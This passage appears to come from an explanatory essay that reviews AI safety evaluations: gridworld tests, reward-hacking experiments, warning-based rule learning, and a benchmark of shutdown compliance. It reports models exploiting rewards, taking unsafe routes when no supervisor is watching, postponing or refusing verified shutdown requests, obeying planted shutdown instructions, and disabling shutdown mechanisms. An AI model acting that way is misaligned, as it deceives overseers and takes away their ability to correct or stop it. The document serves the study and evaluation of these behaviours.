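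With several users, somebody also has to decide how much each person's wishes count. That question can't come up in the original game, which has one user and where θ determines what everything is worth. Paliskara and colleagues had to assign a value to every job before they could score the shared budget.

### Are toy worlds minimal safety checks?

Despite these differences, Leike and colleagues defend their gridworlds as minimal safety checks, because an algorithm that behaves unsafely in a very simple world is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated one. They also warn that a test suite can reveal a problem but can't prove that there isn't one, so passing shows little about a method's safety.

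How much a failure counts against a method depends on how often safe methods fail the same test. Suppose half of all methods are safe in deployment, and the grid passes 90% of the safe ones and 60% of the unsafe ones. Failing then lowers the probability that a method is safe from 50% to 20%, while passing raises it only to 60%. Now suppose the grid leaves out information that safe methods rely on, so that it passes only 50% of them and 40% of the unsafe ones. A failure then lowers the probability only to about 45%.

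Leike and colleagues discuss this objection. They ask how an agent in the tomato world could know that putting the bucket over its head isn't an ingenious solution, like turning on a sprinkler. They reply that designers misstate rewards in real life too, and that a good agent should work out what the designer meant. This demand is fair only if the agent has some evidence of what the designer meant. Language models know a lot about tomatoes and buckets before they start the task, so they make a useful test of the argument.

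### Language models on the old boards

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted all nine worlds to text and tested four language models from 2025. The prompt contained the grid drawn in text characters, the model's own symbol, the possible moves and the last four steps. It didn't mention the goal, the rewards or what the other symbols meant. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps in each world.

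Two of the worlds need explaining. In the absent-supervisor world, a tile on the shortest route always takes 30 points off the hidden score, but takes them off the reward only when a supervisor is present. In the boat race, the agent should sail clockwise round a track. It loses 1 point per step and earns 3 for each arrow it enters in the right direction, so going back and forth over one arrow pays as well as completing laps. In the five worlds where hidden score and reward differ, the averages (hidden score / reward) were:

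| World | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3 Instruct | Qwen3 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent supervisor | 0.4 / 14.8 | 13.4 / 28.1 | 5.4 / 22.5 | 12.3 / 25.8 |
| Off switch | −45.9 / −46.6 | −17.8 / −33.4 | 30.4 / −8.9 | 41.3 / −1.6 |
| Pushing a box | 28.5 / 37.4 | 34.8 / 41.2 | 34.1 / 42.4 | 22.8 / 32.3 |
| Boat race | −14.0 / −19.0 | 12.7 / 9.4 | −9.1 / −19.9 | 48.4 / 24.1 |
| Tomatoes | 3.6 / 10.7 | 3.4 / 13.3 | 5.0 / 5.0 | 3.8 / 7.8 |

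Çağatan and Zhao interpret the gaps as reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer didn't intend. But the prompt never showed the models their reward, and many of them earned very little. In the absent-supervisor world, GPT-5-mini took the short route whether or not a supervisor was present and averaged 28.1, although the long, safe route would have earned about 40. In the boat race, an agent earns about 25 points in 50 steps whether it completes laps or cheats, so GPT-5-mini's 9.4 was poor either way. In the off-switch world, an agent that disabled the switch and walked to the goal would have earned about 38 on both scores. GPT-4.1-mini got −46, mostly because it didn't reach the goal.

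Many of these failures therefore reflect missing information or poor navigation. Çağatan and Zhao tested for missing information in the boat race by telling Qwen3 Instruct to complete laps, and its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. Qwen3 Thinking scored 48.4 without that instruction. Its pass rules out the explanation that no model could work out the task from the drawing.

We can learn almost nothing from the same model's pass in the off-switch world. It scored 41.3, close to the maximum, but in its written reasoning it treated the interruption tile as an item to collect. When the tile stopped it, the model concluded that it must have picked the item up.

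The training experiments give better evidence of reward hacking, because the reward shaped the models' behaviour in them. Çağatan and Zhao used reinforcement learning to train four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In the boat race, the two largest learned to go back and forth over an arrow, earning a reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. In the absent-supervisor world, the largest reached a reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25, roughly what an agent would get by taking the short route only when nobody is watching. In further tests, a longer memory, more precise credit for individual steps and prompts that encouraged exploration didn't fix the problem.

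These failures count against training a model on an incomplete reward, but they don't show that training made the models less safe overall. The largest model's hidden score in the absent-supervisor world was −62.5 before training, so it improved a great deal even as the gap grew.

### Learning from one-bit warnings

Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, gave models more to work with. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash received descriptions of how five of the worlds worked, but not of what was unsafe in them. After every three episodes, the model saw its rewards and a warning for each dangerous step, then rewrote its own rules for the next round. A second version went through the same process without the warnings, and a third kept a fixed instruction to reach the target efficiently. Over three runs, Claude's median hidden scores in the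 final round were:

| World | With warnings | Reward only | Fixed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a box | 43 | 35 | 38 |
| Off switch | 42 | 38 | 38 |
| Absent supervisor | 25 | 17 | 17 |
| Boat race | 20 | −10 | 20 |
| Whisky and gold | 44 | 44 | −4 |

In the last world, drinking the whisky makes most of the agent's later moves random.

Gallego found that with minimal descriptions the models couldn't think of alternative routes, so the warnings didn't help them. A failure under those conditions would have been weak evidence against the method, since it worked once the models understood the board. The successes also rule out the explanation that Claude couldn't plan the safe route.

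These results show much less about safety on a new board. The warnings came from a program that used the hidden score, and they were given on the same board as the test, although Leike and colleagues had specified that an agent should get no feedback on its behaviour in the world used to evaluate it. For the off switch, Claude wrote a rule to avoid cell B, the button, as "a dangerous hazard". This rule doesn't mention accepting shutdown, and it wouldn't help on a board where the button had a different letter.

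Gallego also concludes that reflecting on reward alone makes an agent less safe. But the reward-only agent received the message "No safety warnings" after every episode, including the dangerous ones, which may explain part of the result. A fairer comparison would leave the message out. In the boat race, the reward-only agent also didn't gain reward by misbehaving, since it typically earned −5, while sailing the right way earned 10.

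Neither study tests a value learner, because no human with a hidden θ acts on these boards and the models have no human behaviour to interpret. Gallego's warnings come closest, because an assistant could treat each one as evidence about what the designer wants. *MindZero* (2026) uses a more suitable gridworld, in which a simulated human tries to put together two blocks of particular colours. A helper must infer the colours from her moves and is scored on how much sooner she finishes.

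### Shutdown requests in the middle of real work

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, started from tasks that resemble deployment. They took records of AI agents doing programming work, cut each one off partway through, inserted a request to shut down, and noted whether a model stopped, postponed, refused, or first asked for a check of the request's digital signature. The records covered 50 tasks from each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 sessions in which real developers had worked with a coding agent. The researchers tested seven models with six differently worded requests at ten points in each record, for a total of 63,000 tests.

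Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in the developer sessions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers removed the signature check. They also planted fake shutdown requests in files that the agent read during its task, where the right response was to ignore them. The results on Terminal-Bench were:

| Model | Didn't comply, check available | Didn't comply, no check | Obeyed a planted request |
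|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

In the off-switch game, the assistant knows that the stop signal comes from the human. Without that knowledge, ignoring the signal can be the right choice. Suppose an action is worth +10 or −10, the human sends a stop signal for every bad action, and an intruder sends one for some of the good actions. An assistant that is initially 60% sure the action is good should obey unless the intruder sends a signal for more than two-thirds of good actions. If it is initially 95% sure, it should ignore the signal once that share exceeds about one in nineteen. Some of the non-compliance without a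 signature check may therefore be reasonable caution.

That excuse doesn't cover requests the model has verified, and in the developer sessions, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed the signature. Some models gave unfinished work as their reason for not complying. On the benchmarks, most non-compliant responses carried on with the task, so a monitor that looked only for explicit refusals would have missed them.

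Real developer sessions are also harder to recognise as a test. Two other language models judged how likely each record was to come from an evaluation. The developer sessions averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 for genuine records of deployed agents, while both benchmarks scored about 0.95 or higher.

On a small grid, a researcher can calculate when the best assistant should stop, but nobody can do that in this more realistic setting, where the assistant is halfway through a programming task. The method also starts when the request arrives, so it can't detect an agent that prevents people from sending one. The fruit-picking agent in Hudson's grid, which avoided places where someone might correct it, would have passed. A test can catch such behaviour only if the off switch is part of its environment, as it was in the 2017 gridworld. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind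 by Schlatter and colleagues, in which some language models disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks.

### A checklist for reading such a paper

Six questions help to show how far a result carries. The answers here are for Milli and Dragan's experiment with the coloured tiles.

1. Which claim does the experiment test? It tests whether an assistant that expects teaching infers more from people who are teaching. A negative result counts against the assistant's model of people, not against the theorem.
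2. Which assumptions did the researchers build in? The assistant knew all eight possible rewards, the true reward never changed, there was one person at a time, and every move was visible.
3. Whose model of the human did they use? The decisive test used recordings of real people, so it wasn't circular.
4. Did they calculate the assistant's behaviour exactly or train it? They calculated its beliefs by Bayes' rule, so poor training can't explain the result. But the assistant only guessed the reward and never acted on its guess.
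5. How large was the effect? The pragmatic assistant had a clear advantage with simulated teachers and none with real people.
6. Which step towards deployment did they take? They replaced the simulated human with real people and kept the rest of the toy world. To learn how a chat assistant should interpret its users, researchers would also have to drop the list of eight rewards and let people respond to the assistant's guesses.
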